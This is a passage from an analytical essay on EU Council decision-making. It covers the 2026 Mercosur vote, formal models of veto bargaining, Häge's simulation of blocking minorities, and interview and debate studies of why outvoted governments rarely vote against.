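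A vote in January 2026 on the trade agreement with Mercosur, a group of South American countries, makes the promise look weaker still. The Commission had split off the trade part of the agreement so that this part needed only a qualified majority. According to a French Senate text, France and several other states had been trying since December 2024 to assemble a blocking minority. The Council approved the signature on 9 January, as a letter from the European Commission (2026) confirms. France, Poland, Hungary, Austria and Ireland voted against, Belgium abstained and the other 21 voted in favour, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

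Denmark, Greece and Spain were therefore in the majority, although *Not dead yet* had named all three as parties to the Luxembourg commitment. If they had sided with France, the agreement would have failed, because those three together with France, Ireland and Poland have 39% of the EU's population. Either France appealed to them and they refused, or it saw no point in asking. France did get a concession, since the governments agreed to investigate imports of certain farm products automatically once they passed a 5% threshold, instead of the 10% that the Commission had proposed. The majority also did not depend on French cooperation in the way it had depended on Slovak or Hungarian cooperation in 2015. A French refusal to apply the lower tariffs would have achieved little, because goods that enter the EU through Spain or the Netherlands can travel on to France.

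## How a veto can change a proposal without being used

People who expect someone to block a proposal often change it or drop it first. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions". One of his examples was British foreign policy. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official, had said that public opinion had forced the Foreign Office to change course only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich objected that officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to their next move. Because they avoided policies that would have caused an outcry, they seldom had to reverse one.

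A veto in the Council could work the same way. Political scientists have built simple models of how far a proposer would give way to someone with a veto, and when that person would still have to use it.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal tried to explain local public spending in the United States. In many places, a school board or similar body proposes a budget, and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to the reversion point, a level that the law sets in advance. A board that wants the largest possible budget will therefore propose the largest one that a majority still prefers to the reversion point.

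Suppose a law's strictness is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Existing law is at 20, the proposer wants 90, and a government with a veto wants 40. Each prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. Existing law is 20 points from the veto holder's ideal, so the holder accepts any proposal from 20 to 60. The proposer knows this and offers 60. The holder accepts, and the new law is 30 points below what the proposer would have chosen without the veto.

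However, the veto protects its holder only from a worse law. A law at 60 is exactly as far from the holder's ideal as the old law at 20, so the holder is no better off than before. The proposer keeps the whole benefit of the change because it alone decides what to offer.

The result also depends heavily on existing law:

| Existing law | What the holder accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 |
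| 10 | 10 to 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
| 40 | Only 40 | No change |
| 50 | 30 to 50 | No change |

A veto is less useful to its holder the more the holder dislikes existing law. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters can be better off if a school board may levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting the board's budget then no longer leaves schools with no money. In Oregon, the amount a district could raise without a vote was based on what it had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year. The model implies that voters in a district that had spent little in 1916 would be under more pressure to approve a large budget sixty years later.

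If each side knows what the other wants, a veto holder gains nothing by rejecting the first offer and waiting for the next, according to a proof by David Primo reported in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004). The proposer would offer 60 in the last round, so the holder has no reason to expect more in any earlier round, however patient the holder is.

### More than one veto holder

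When the Council needs unanimity, the proposer has to satisfy 27 governments. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) extends the reasoning to such cases. A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change existing policy, and the "winset" is all the alternatives that every veto player would accept.

Suppose a second government with a veto wants 30. It accepts only proposals between 20 and 40, so the proposer must offer 40 instead of 60. A third government that wants 25 brings the offer down to 30. A fourth that wants 35 has no effect, because it would accept everything the other three accept. If any government with a veto prefers existing law to every alternative, no change is possible. Tsebelis points out that control over the proposal matters less as the winset shrinks, because the proposer has fewer alternatives to choose from.

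Under qualified majority, the proposer can leave out the least willing governments. If it can do without the three that want 25, 30 and 35 but still needs the one that wants 40, it can offer 60 again. This higher offer illustrates the difference between the shadow of the veto and the shadow of the vote. The Luxembourg veto would bring the offer back down only if other governments were willing to help one of the three.

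### When a veto has a cost and may fail

A government that blocks a law annoys its partners and may need their help the following month. An appeal to a vital interest can also fail, as Britain's did in 1982. The discussion so far has left out both problems.

A small extension of the model can allow for both. It is only an illustration and does not come from the literature. Let *c* be what the holder loses by using the veto, measured in points on the same scale, and *p* the probability that the others honour it. The holder loses *c* whether or not the others honour the veto. If they do not, the proposal becomes law.

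Let *d* be the distance between the proposal and the holder's ideal. If the holder accepts, it loses *d*. If it uses the veto, it pays *c*, keeps existing law with probability *p*, and otherwise ends up with the proposal anyway. Its average loss is therefore *c* + 20*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*. The holder accepts as long as accepting is no worse:

*d* ≤ *c* + 20*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Subtracting (1 − *p*)*d* from both sides leaves *pd* ≤ *c* + 20*p*, and dividing by *p* gives:

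*d* ≤ 20 + *c*/*p*

The holder now tolerates a proposal as far from its ideal as existing law, plus *c*/*p*. Its limit on the scale rises from 60 to 60 + *c*/*p*. With a cost of 5, the outcomes are:

| Chance that others honour the veto | *c*/*p* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 65 |
| 50% | 10 | 70 |
| 25% | 20 | 80 |
| One in six or less | 30 or more | 90 |

Doubt about whether a veto will hold gives the holder less reason to use it, because the holder loses *c* points every time but benefits only when the veto holds. If using the veto loses the holder 5 points and it works half the time, the holder must stand to gain at least 10 points for it to be worth using. Once *c*/*p* reaches 30, the holder would accept 90, and the proposer can ask for everything it wants. A veto that works one time in six reaches that point when using it loses the holder 5 points, compared with 30 for a veto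 that always works.

A veto under unanimity always succeeds, so *p* is 1, whereas an appeal to a vital interest depends on allies. If such an appeal had an even chance of success and the same drawbacks as a legal veto, it would hold the proposer to 70 instead of 65. A government may also gain from using a veto if its voters applaud it for standing up to Brussels, and it would then reject some proposals that it prefers to existing law.

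The result depends on when the holder incurs *c*. If partners resent only successful vetoes, the holder incurs *c* only when its veto succeeds, and its limit is 65 whatever the value of *p*. Doubt about the others' support then does not make it more willing to accept a bad proposal.

A proposer that expects a veto to fail may prefer to provoke it. If the cost is 5, the proposer never gains by doing so. But suppose the cost is 1 and the others honour the veto only one time in five. The holder would accept 65. If the proposer asks for 90 instead, the holder uses its veto, and the average outcome is 76 (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 90), which is better for the proposer than 65. A veto that has a low cost but is rarely honoured can therefore be used often and usually fail, even when everyone fully understands the situation.

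### Why vetoes still happen

If a veto is reliable and both sides have full information, it should never be used, because the proposer won't make an offer it knows the holder will reject. When vetoes do happen, the usual explanation is that the proposer misjudged what the holder would accept.

Suppose again that the holder can veto without penalty and the veto always works, but the proposer does not know whether the holder wants 40 or 30. Existing law is at 20, so a holder that wants 30 accepts nothing above 40. The proposer can offer 40, which either holder would accept, and move the law 20 points. Or it can offer 60, which would move the law 40 points but succeeds only if the holder wants 40. Offering 60 moves the law further on average if the holder is more than 50% likely to want 40. In Cameron and McCarty's general condition, the proposer takes the risk when the chance of facing the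 stricter holder is below (*m* − *e*)/(*m* − *q*), where *m* is the more moderate holder's ideal, *e* the stricter holder's and *q* existing law. Here that is (40 − 30)/(40 − 20), or 50%.

If the proposer thinks there is a 70% chance that the holder wants 40, it will offer 60 and face a veto 30% of the time. After a veto, it may regret not offering 40, which the stricter holder would have accepted, but the risk was reasonable.

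Proposers take fewer risks when they want less. A proposer that wants 50 instead of 90 would risk a veto only if the chance of facing the stricter veto holder was below a third. One that wants 40 need not take any risk. Vetoes should therefore be more common when the two sides are further apart, and American experience fits this. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* counts 434 vetoes by US presidents from 1945 to 1992, about 2% of the bills Congress passed. For very important bills passed when the president's opponents controlled Congress, the rate was as high as 20%.

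**Threats.** A veto holder can try to prevent a misjudgement by announcing in advance what it will reject, but it has a reason to exaggerate. A government that wants 40 would like the proposer to think it wants 30, because the proposer would then offer exactly 40. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) analyses what such talk can achieve when it carries no penalty. In the more informative of the two possible outcomes, the holder's words reveal only which of two broad groups it belongs to, and the proposer then offers either its own favourite policy or a compromise.

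Suppose there is a third possibility, that the holder wants 80 and would happily accept 90. The proposer thinks there is a 30% chance that the holder wants 80, a 30% chance that it wants 40 and a 40% chance that it wants 30. If the two don't talk, the proposer's best offer is 60. A holder that wants 80 likes 90 better than any compromise and has no reason to threaten a veto, so a proposer that hears a threat can rule that holder out. The chance that the holder wants 40 is now only three in seven, so the proposer's best offer falls from 60 to 40 without anyone using a veto.

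A government may threaten a veto it would not use. One that wants 60, for example, would accept 90 over existing law at 20, but by threatening a veto it may get a compromise it likes better. Matthews also found that only the compromise is ever vetoed, because a veto holder that makes no threat accepts the proposer's favourite policy, while one that makes a threat may want a larger concession than the compromise offers.

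Researchers disagree about whether veto threats are only talk. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* presents a later model in which the president's threats are credible and Congress does not act as a single body. The second change, at least, makes the model more like the Council, where a proposal's supporters also have to agree among themselves.

When the proposer is unsure what the veto holder wants, repeated offers give the holder a chance to build a reputation. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* studies how US presidents used both vetoes and threats to win concessions from a hostile Congress. A president may veto a bill he prefers to existing law to look tougher and get a better bill.

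On the same scale, suppose that a veto would convince the proposer that the holder wants 30, and that the proposer would then offer 40. A holder that really wants 40 would get exactly that by vetoing the first offer, unless the talks collapse. If there is a 50% chance of collapse, its average loss from vetoing is 10 points, so it accepts a first offer of up to 50 but rejects 60. Such a veto becomes more tempting when it is easier to return to a proposal.

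A veto holder's reputation can also carry over from one law to the next. In an earlier model, Nolan McCarty showed that a proposer may make generous offers early in a relationship so that the veto holder has no reason to prove how tough it is. Governments in the Council meet far more often than any president vetoes a bill, so a first veto could affect many later negotiations.

**Publicity.** Proposers sometimes provoke a veto on purpose. In what Cameron and McCarty call the "blame game", Congress sends the president a popular bill because it expects a veto and wants voters to see it. Observers should be able to predict such a veto, unlike one caused by misjudgement. The political scientist John Gilmour found that newspaper reporters had predicted most presidential vetoes, which counts against misjudgement as the main explanation in the United States. The blame game is harder to play in working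 parties and Coreper, where officials negotiate in private.

The proposer can also misjudge the veto itself. Suppose that using it costs 5. If the holder is sure that the others will honour its veto but the proposer thinks the chance is only 50%, the proposer offers 70 and the holder, whose limit is 65, rejects it. If instead the proposer is sure and the holder thinks the chance is only 50%, the proposer offers 65 although the holder would have accepted 70. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, describe someone who gives way to a threat and later discovers that the other side never intended to carry it out. They call this kind of mistake the "rule of misanticipated reactions". The offer therefore depends on what the proposer believes about the veto, and if nobody has used the veto for decades, the proposer has had little chance to correct a mistaken belief.

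### Proposals that the Commission does not make

If a government with a veto is content with existing law, a well-informed proposer does not bother to propose anything. The Commission proposes most EU laws, so part of a veto's effect may be that some proposals never reach the Council.

König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, argue that the Commission tries to avoid proposals that would divide the Council and chooses ones on which governments want to move in the same direction. They used expert estimates of what the then 15 governments wanted on 162 disputed issues from Commission proposals made between 1999 and 2001. Where both existing law and a government's position were known, 64% of positions favoured more European integration than existing law and 28% favoured existing law. Only 8% favoured less integration, even though the researchers had deliberately picked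 controversial proposals.

That pattern would appear if the Commission selected its proposals carefully, but also if most governments wanted more integration in those years. The data do not include the proposals that the Commission decided against. Its selection is imperfect, since more than a quarter of the known positions matched existing law. König and Junge conclude that the Commission cannot foresee everything governments will want during negotiations that sometimes last more than a year.

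Other researchers also doubt that the Commission can reliably predict the Council's reaction. In *The imperfect agenda-setter*, Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge (2017) argue that the Commission's proposals are more likely to fail when it is uncertain whose support will be decisive in the Council and the European Parliament. They studied proposals from November 1993 to December 2009 and treated withdrawal by the Commission as a sign of failure. The mechanism is the same as in the choice between offering 40 and 60, except that a proposal in trouble is withdrawn rather than vetoed.

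The Commission's proposals also come from different departments, which have different sources of information. In *One agenda-setter or many?*, Rauh compared 2,237 proposals with the resulting laws and measured how much of the text had changed. Some departments anticipated the final law better than others. A text may hardly change because the department predicted the governments' wishes well or because it had persuaded them beforehand.

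This makes it hard to tell who influences whom. The Commission gets most of its proposals adopted, but *European Commission's Agenda-setting Influence* raises the question of whether the Commission still has independent influence if it must first tailor those proposals to what the Council and the European Parliament will accept. Bachrach and Baratz made the same point about American presidents. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, the bills' adoption does not show that he has power over Congress.

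### What a record without vetoes can mean

In the example, very different situations produce the same voting record:

| Situation | Proposal | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| The holder wants 40 and has a free, reliable veto | 60 | None |
| The holder wants 40, a veto costs 5 and works half the time | 70 | None |
| The holder wants 40, a veto costs 5 and works one time in ten | 90 | None |
| The holder wants 80 and has a free, reliable veto | 90 | None |
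| The holder wants 20 and has a free, reliable veto | No proposal | None |

The veto is strongest in the last row, where it prevents any change. In the third row it is worthless, and in the fourth it is irrelevant because the holder likes the proposal. Someone who saw only the votes could not tell these cases apart. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we cannot infer anything about how much power a veto confers from how often it is used.

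Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the problem with an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man stops at once. He may have feared the gun, or he may be a soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed. Similarly, a government in the Council may accept a compromise because it fears a veto, because it thinks a partner's objection is reasonable, or because it never wanted anything more ambitious.

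Comparing what governments ask for with what they get does not solve the problem, because governments may also adjust their demands to what they expect to get. Häge's *Bargaining power in informal decision-making in the Council of the European Union* examines the Council's 2006 negotiations on an air quality directive and finds that larger states made more demands than smaller ones. If small states ask for less because they expect to lose, they will seem more successful than they are. The study covers only one law, though, and small states may also have made fewer demands because they had fewer officials to draft them or fewer interests at stake.

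Because of this ambiguity, silence cannot count as evidence of a powerful veto, since a forgotten veto would produce the same silence. Friedrich's rule for inferring influence required at least one visible reversal, which he took as a sign that people had probably adjusted their behaviour in other cases. By that standard, the directives that Britain and Spain held up in 1999 are better evidence of the Luxembourg veto's influence than the quiet years since.

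A better test would look at the content of laws. In the example, a strong veto and a worthless one leave the same voting record, but the resulting laws are 30 points apart. To detect that difference, researchers need to know what the proposer would have asked for without a veto. Cameron considers this especially hard in the United States, where every president has had the same veto and there is nothing to compare it with. The Council allows more comparison because its voting rule differs between subjects and has changed over time.

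## How the search for blocking minorities produces consensus

In the examples so far, it was clear from the start who held a veto. Under qualified majority, a government usually needs partners to block anything. According to Institut Delors (2018), a think tank that summarised Novak's study of majority voting, negotiators mainly want to find out whether a blocking minority exists. The presidency decides when to propose adopting the text based on the answer.

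Häge collected similar evidence from interviews, in which national representatives said they check for a blocking minority throughout the talks. The Commission tries to split such groups, while lobbyists who want to prevent a law, such as the tobacco industry with advertising rules, try to hold them together. Häge's computer model shows how the search for blocking minorities could produce consensus even if no government is aiming for it.

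### The model step by step

The program applies the same simple rules to every state and records what happens to the group as a whole:

1. Each state receives a random position on a grid of 21 by 21 points. The two directions represent two disputed issues.
2. The states take turns, in a new random order each round. States on the same point form a group.
3. If a state's group is already large enough to block, the state stays where it is.
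4. Otherwise the state looks at the nearest group, or the largest of the nearest if several are equally close. It joins if that group is at least as large as its own. If the group is smaller, the state stays and expects the others to come to it.
5. The run ends after a full round in which one group has become large enough to adopt the proposal alone, which means a contested decision. It also ends once every state belongs to a group that can block. This counts as consensus, because the groups then need one another's agreement.

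The states know only each other's current positions. Häge considers this realistic because negotiators facing many governments and several issues cannot work out the best possible bargain, but they can see who holds a similar view.

### An example with eight states

Suppose there is only one issue, on a scale from 0 to 20, and adopting a law takes six of eight states. Three states can then block it. They move in alphabetical order:

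| State | Starting position | Move | Group afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Joins B at 2 | A, B |
| B | 2 | Stays, because C is nearest but alone | A, B |
| C | 4 | Joins A and B at 2 | A, B, C |
| D | 8 | Joins E at 10 | D, E |
| E | 10 | Stays, because F is nearest but alone | D, E |
| F | 11 | Joins D and E at 10 | D, E, F |
| G | 13 | Joins the group at 10, because H is equally close but alone | D, E, F, G |
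| H | 16 | Joins the group at 10 | D, E, F, G, H |

After one round, three states are at 2 and five are at 10. Neither group has the six votes it needs to pass a law, and both can block, so the run ends in consensus. The two groups still want very different laws, but they have to compromise to get any law.

Now suppose that adoption takes only five states, so blocking takes four. Every state makes the same moves, but the five at 10 can adopt the law alone, and A, B and C cannot stop them.

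The order of moves can also change the result. If the states move in reverse order under the lower threshold, G and H are still separate from the group at 10 after the first round. In the second round, A, B, C, G and H all join that group, which brings all eight states together. Because single runs depend so much on chance, Häge ran the model 1,000 times for each number of members.

### Predicted and observed rates

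For 1994 to 2006, Häge set the threshold at 72% and changed only the number of members. Consensus here means no votes against and no abstentions.

| Members | Years | Predicted rate | Observed average | Range of yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1994 | 89% | 75% | One year only |
| 15 | 1995 to 2003 | 85% | 82% | 74% to 97% |
| 25 | 2004 to 2006 | 85% | 86% | 78% to 91% |

The model's total squared error is 95% lower than that of a 50% prediction. But 50% is an easy benchmark, since consensus in the Council was already known to be common and Häge designed the model to produce a high rate. A constant guess of 82% would have fitted these years better than the model, although choosing that figure would have required seeing the data first.

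The steadiness of the rate is better evidence, because Häge did not design the model to produce it. Most other explanations imply that consensus should become harder as the EU grows, because governments' wishes become more varied, logrolling becomes more complicated, and newcomers have to learn any norm of compromise. *Institutional Change and Legislative Stability* (Van Aken, 2012) also found no significant effect of enlargement on how often the Council held recorded votes between 1995 and 2010.

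In the model, enlargement matters little because the share of members needed to block hardly changes. At a threshold of 72%, blocking takes 4 states out of 12, 5 out of 15 or 8 out of 25, about a third each time. Up to three separate blocking groups can therefore exist at once, whatever the size of the EU.

The voting threshold affects the size of the winning coalition much more than the number of members does. Häge tried every membership size from 6 to 30 states with thresholds from 51% to 90%. The typical winning coalition grew with the threshold until it included every state, usually at a threshold of 65% to 70%. Adding members made a small difference only when the threshold was low. Under unanimity, the states would have no reason to form groups, since each can block alone.

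### The batteries directive

Negotiations over the batteries directive in the second half of 2004 show how such groups formed. Häge traced the governments' positions through Council documents and interviews with four officials. Most governments wanted to ban cadmium, a toxic metal, but they disagreed about batteries for cordless power tools. France opposed any ban because it feared the loss of hundreds of jobs at a battery factory. Germany, Italy and Ireland wanted to exempt power tools or allow a long transition, while Sweden and Denmark wanted an immediate and complete ban.

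The second dispute was about how many used batteries each country would have to collect. Italy, the United Kingdom and Latvia asked for a target of 40% of the batteries sold, to be reached after ten years. Germany and several others supported the Dutch presidency's target of 60%, and Denmark wanted to go further.

The working party discussed the proposal seven times, then passed it back and forth with Coreper four times. Over those weeks, most governments moderated their positions. The presidency suggested exempting power tools without a time limit but reviewing the exemption after four years. Most opponents of a ban accepted this, as did Cyprus, Hungary and Poland, which had favoured a ban.

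By the time ministers met on 20 December, there were three large groups:

| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
| France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Hungary and Ireland | 117 |
| Italy, the United Kingdom and six smaller states | 104 |
| Spain, Belgium, Sweden and six smaller states | 91 |

Slovenia stood alone, and Luxembourg had taken no position. Under the rules at the time, it took 90 votes to block the text and 232 to adopt it. Each group could therefore block it, but no two groups could adopt it together, even with the votes of Slovenia and Luxembourg.

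The ministers compromised. They exempted power tools but stated that the review should aim at a ban, and they set the collection target at 45% after ten years. Four governments still abstained. Belgium thought the ban too weak, Ireland objected that the wording prejudged the review, and Italy and Greece found the collection target too high.

This case supports the model's account of how groups form better than its account of how governments vote. Every group could block, so the model would predict consensus, but the abstentions made the decision contested. The four governments came from all three groups and together had only 60 votes, too few to block the text. Once the groups had agreed on a compromise, individual members could dissent without putting it at risk.

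The Dutch presidency also created a new position and drew governments to it from both sides. The model does not allow for this, because in it a state can only join a position that another state already holds.

### What the model leaves out

Unlike the governments in the previous section's models, those in Häge's model never compare an offer with the reversion point, which is usually existing law. If existing law in the example were at 3, state A, which wants 1, would be much better off with no new law than with one at 10. Yet A joins the group at 10 when the states move in reverse order under the lower threshold. Häge defends this by arguing that a state outside a blocking group has no influence anyway, and by citing earlier research which found that reversion points matter little in Council negotiations.

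Leaving out the reversion point also means that no proposal ever fails in Häge's model. When every state belongs to a blocking group, the groups may compromise or fail to agree, but Häge counts all these runs as consensus because the Council eventually adopts 90% to 95% of proposals. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (von Ondarza and Stürzer, 2024) warns, however, that such a division into several large groups can delay a decision for a long time or block it permanently.

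The main version of the model also gives every state one vote. In an appendix, Häge added the real voting weights and population thresholds, and in some runs let small states move first. The predicted rate of consensus for 1994 to 2006 then ranged from 82% to 94%, depending on the version and the number of members. With all the rules in force at the time, the predictions became more accurate for 12 members but less accurate for 25. The high predicted rate does not seem to depend on treating small and large states alike.

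It depends more on the assumption that blocking groups wait for the remaining states. In a typical run with 25 members, the states had formed groups of 12, 9, 3 and 1 after two rounds. Adoption required 18 votes, so the two largest groups could have agreed on a text and outvoted the other four states. The program instead ran another round, which left all 25 states in two blocking groups, of 13 and 12, and therefore produced consensus. Häge argues that waiting is rational because a larger group can win a better compromise, and that either blocking group can insist on waiting. In that run, the smaller group grew from 9 to 12.

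The model can explain why governments outside a blocking minority look for partners. It does not cover how the groups then settle on a text, so it cannot explain how far the law changes as a result.

### The lower threshold after 2014

The Treaty of Lisbon provided a test by lowering the main voting threshold from 74% of weighted votes to 65% of the population in November 2014. If all 27 states had equal votes, the old threshold would require 20 votes to adopt a proposal and 8 to block it, so three blocking groups could exist at once. The new threshold would require 18 to adopt and 10 to block, so only two could. Häge predicted that the consensus rate would fall from 88% to 63%. With real voting weights, the appendix gives a consensus rate of at least 90% under the old rules and 55% to 64% under the new ones.

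Other explanations of consensus lead to different expectations, as Häge (2014) set out in *The Lisbon Treaty's change to Council voting rules will have important implications* before the rules changed. The voting threshold should make no difference if governments simply agree, follow a norm of compromise or want every state's support so that all of them apply the law. If consensus comes from logrolling, a lower threshold should shrink majorities because supporters need to trade fewer votes.

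The model's prediction was very accurate for 2015 to 2023 but seems to have been far too high for earlier years. László found that 65% of 784 acts under qualified majority between 2015 and 2023 drew no votes against or abstentions. Pircher (2021), in *How differentiated politicisation affects voting behaviour in the Council*, reports almost the same rate, 64%, for 2010 to 2019, which includes nearly five years under the old threshold. Von Ondarza and Stürzer also found 64%, for more than 1,300 votes from December 2009 to September 2023. Subtracting László's acts from theirs leaves a rate of about 60% for the years before 2015, far below the 88% that the model predicts. This estimate is rough because the two counts do not cover exactly the same acts.

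The rate therefore seems to have fallen before the threshold did. Part of the earlier fall may come from changes in which acts the register includes, but that would not explain why the rate did not drop further after 2014. This counts against the model and, less strongly, against logrolling.

### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The fall in consensus over the past two years is a different problem for the model, which predicts the same rate for every year in which the threshold and the number of members stay the same. Neither has changed since the United Kingdom left in 2020. The latest level of consensus is less of a problem. Von Ondarza's figure of 53.6% is only slightly below the 55% to 64% that the model predicts under the current rules, and with just 97 votes the gap could easily be due to chance.

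Consensus also varied widely under fixed rules in earlier years. László found that the share of contested acts ranged from 5.6% under one six-month presidency to 71.4% under another. An average half-year had about 44 acts, so chance alone would seldom push the share below 20% or above 50%, although it would vary more in half-years with fewer acts. The share also differed by subject, with governments contesting nearly two-thirds of acts on the environment and on employment and social policy, but only about a third on justice and home affairs.

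The model cannot reproduce such differences because it always draws starting positions at random from the whole grid. In reality, a crisis may bring governments closer together before they start negotiating, which is how EUmatrix explains the high rates of the pandemic years.

Domestic politics may matter too. Pircher and Mike Farjam compared governments' votes from 2010 to 2019 with the positions of parties at home. On the environment and on justice and home affairs, governments' votes depended on how Eurosceptic the opposition parties were, but not on how Eurosceptic the governments themselves were. Pircher suggests that governments may have been trying to avoid losing voters to those parties. A government with that motive could help win a concession and still vote against the final text. *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union* (Novak 2014) argues that other governments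 may join the majority to avoid blame for losing.

Some recent votes do look like the contested runs in the model. In summer 2026 the Council adopted a regulation to strengthen farmers' position in the food supply chain. Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden voted against it, and Denmark, Estonia and Germany abstained (Council of the EU, 2026). Those six states have about a quarter of the EU's population, so they were well short of a blocking minority.

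If governments are now more willing to outvote one another, as von Ondarza believes, the model's assumption about waiting may hold less well than it did. Blocking groups that settle as soon as they have enough votes would outvote more of the remaining states, and consensus would become less common even if the rules stayed the same. Published votes cannot confirm this, because they don't show how long the majority waited or for whom.

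## Why governments that lose seldom vote against

When a blocking minority breaks up, the governments left in it can still vote against the law, but most of them vote in favour. The political scientist Stéphanie Novak asked negotiators why as part of the same study that compared the votes of 1988 and 2008. Between 2006 and 2010, Novak held about 60 interviews with national representatives, people who had chaired meetings for the presidency, Council secretariat officials and two Commission representatives. Some of the interviewees had worked in the Council before it began to publish votes in 1993. A shorter account, *The Opacity of Consensus* (Novak 2011), draws on 45 interviews from 2006 to 2008.

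Novak concludes that most of these governments are still dissatisfied with the law but stay silent because they have lost. Each presidency wants as many laws adopted as possible in its six months, so it looks for a qualified majority and normally stops negotiating once it has one. A minister who can no longer block the law gains little by opposing it in public, and voters may see a vote against it as proof of a defeat.

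### How a blocking minority disappears

Participants in a Council meeting keep track of how a vote would go, but nobody calls one. Delegations deliberately keep their positions vague. If a government declares its support early, the presidency will save its concessions for others, and if the government flatly refuses, the presidency will look for votes elsewhere. Governments therefore tend to take a hard line in the meeting and hint in private at what would win their support.

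The presidency hears all these hints, so it knows more than any other delegation. Novak's interviewees described several ways of using that advantage:

- It calls on supporters first, so that opponents hesitate to speak.
- It suspends the meeting, talks to one or two delegations alone, and returns to announce a compromise with a qualified majority. If the text is the same as before, the others assume that the presidency has made a promise in private.
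- It avoids asking who is against. Instead it says that it intends to send the text to the ministers as an A item, and the opponents conclude that they are outnumbered.

Under today's rules, losing one member can be enough to destroy a blocking minority. Suppose that only Germany, Italy, Poland and Hungary oppose a law. They have 42.06% of the EU's population and can block it. If the presidency wins over Hungary, the other three still have 39.95%, but a blocking minority needs at least four states. Winning over Germany, Italy or Poland instead would have the same effect. The presidency therefore has to satisfy only one of the four, and each has a reason to settle before the others do. The remaining three may get only cosmetic concessions, which let them join the majority without losing face.

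In the years that Novak studied, a government also had to make a deliberate effort to put its opposition on record. After Coreper had agreed on a text, the presidency emailed the delegations and asked those that wanted to vote against or abstain to reply by a deadline. A delegation that did not reply counted as a supporter. The votes were already in the electronic system when the ministers met.

Novak found two exceptions to this pattern. Presidencies usually kept negotiating if a large state refused to be outvoted or if a government said the law threatened a vital interest. In 2014 Novak expected both exceptions to survive that year's change in the voting rules. The first evidently does not always hold, since the majority outvoted France on the Mercosur agreement in 2026.

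### What a vote against costs

Some of the disadvantages of voting against a law arise in Brussels. The Commission and the presidency may regard a vote against as a lack of respect for their work, and the government will need their goodwill in later negotiations. It will also hold the presidency one day and want the other governments to cooperate. Because the voting threshold is high, only a few governments can vote against a law that passes, so they stand out. A Spanish representative compared such a government to a fly in milk.

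Voting against a law can also hurt a government at home. Ministers face journalists after a meeting and would have to explain why they voted against the law and failed to get what they wanted. Their political opponents can use the vote against them, and they may later have to ask their own parliament to implement a law they opposed. Some governments instruct their delegations not to publicise defeats.

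A minister could also blame Brussels and present a vote against as proof of having fought hard. Novak accepts that this happens but considers it less common. The interviews are good evidence of what officials expect from voters and journalists, but they cannot show whether voters would punish a minister for being outvoted.

### An absorbed norm of consensus

Dorothee Heisenberg and the political scientist Jeffrey Lewis give more weight to habit and shared standards. In their view, officials who meet almost every day learn that they should accommodate one another and avoid isolating a colleague. Lewis called consensus a "reflex". A negotiator who has absorbed the norm follows it without weighing the consequences each time.

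Warntjen (2009), in *Mode(l)s of Decision-Making in the Council of the European Union*, explains why it is hard to test this view against one based on self-interest. Lewis himself pointed out that a government that may be in the minority next week has a selfish reason not to outvote others today. Heisenberg also mentioned vote trading as a possible cause of consensus. Even an angry reaction to a government that breaks the consensus fits both views, since it could show that people believe in the norm or that breaking it has bad consequences for that government.

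Some evidence could still separate them. If negotiators have absorbed a norm of accommodation, a presidency should keep looking for a solution even after it has enough votes. Novak's interviewees said it usually stops. Newcomers should also dissent less as they learn the norm. Sweden voted against many proposals in its first year and fewer later, but Warntjen notes that politics at home could explain this. But the states that joined in 2004 contested more decisions over time. Warntjen also cites Jan Beyers's study of Belgian officials, which found no clear link between how much contact they had with Brussels and how European their outlook was.

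Britain's departure also helps test whether self-interest or habit keeps governments from dissenting. A government about to leave no longer needs to protect its future relations in the Council, so it should dissent more openly if self-interest had held it back, whereas a habit should last for some time. *Enduring consensus* (Novak, Rozenberg and Bendjaballah, 2020) reports that 20% of the acts adopted in 2019 were contested only because Britain abstained. This fits self-interest better, but Britain had already dissented often for years, and it may have abstained on laws simply because they would soon not apply to it.

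Novak and colleagues think both explanations are partly right. They used 99 interviews from the Council and the European Parliament, mostly from 2007–2008 and 2016–2019. Negotiators in the two periods described consensus in similar terms. One negotiator said in 2018 that their government opposed a package of transport laws but would not block an agreement.

The evidence suggests that calculation explains the final vote better than the norm does. The norm may still matter indirectly, because isolation harms a government only if its colleagues disapprove of dissent.

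### Disagreement in filmed debates

If silent votes conceal disagreement, that disagreement should be visible before the vote. Since December 2009 the Council has had to debate draft laws in public, and it streams these debates online. Wratil and Hobolt (2019), in *Public deliberations in the Council of the European Union*, studied 89 debates among finance ministers between 2010 and 2015. They transcribed the speeches in English, and coders rated each government's view of the draft law on a five-point scale from full approval to full disapproval. A second coding of some debates gave similar results, with a reliability score of 0.82 out of 1.

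Wratil and Hobolt then compared the speeches with 2,194 later votes on 80 acts. Governments dissented in 3.8% of these votes, with 53 votes against and 30 abstentions. For 1,745 of the votes, the researchers had a rating of the government's position in an earlier debate. Governments that had mostly or fully approved of the text dissented in 1% of cases or fewer. Those that had mostly or fully disapproved dissented in 18% of cases, half of them by voting against. In the other 82%, the government spoke against the text and later voted for it.

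Open dissent also mostly concerned one subject, the EU budget, which drew 74 of the 83 dissenting votes. All other acts together drew only nine, even though these were the years of the eurozone crisis.

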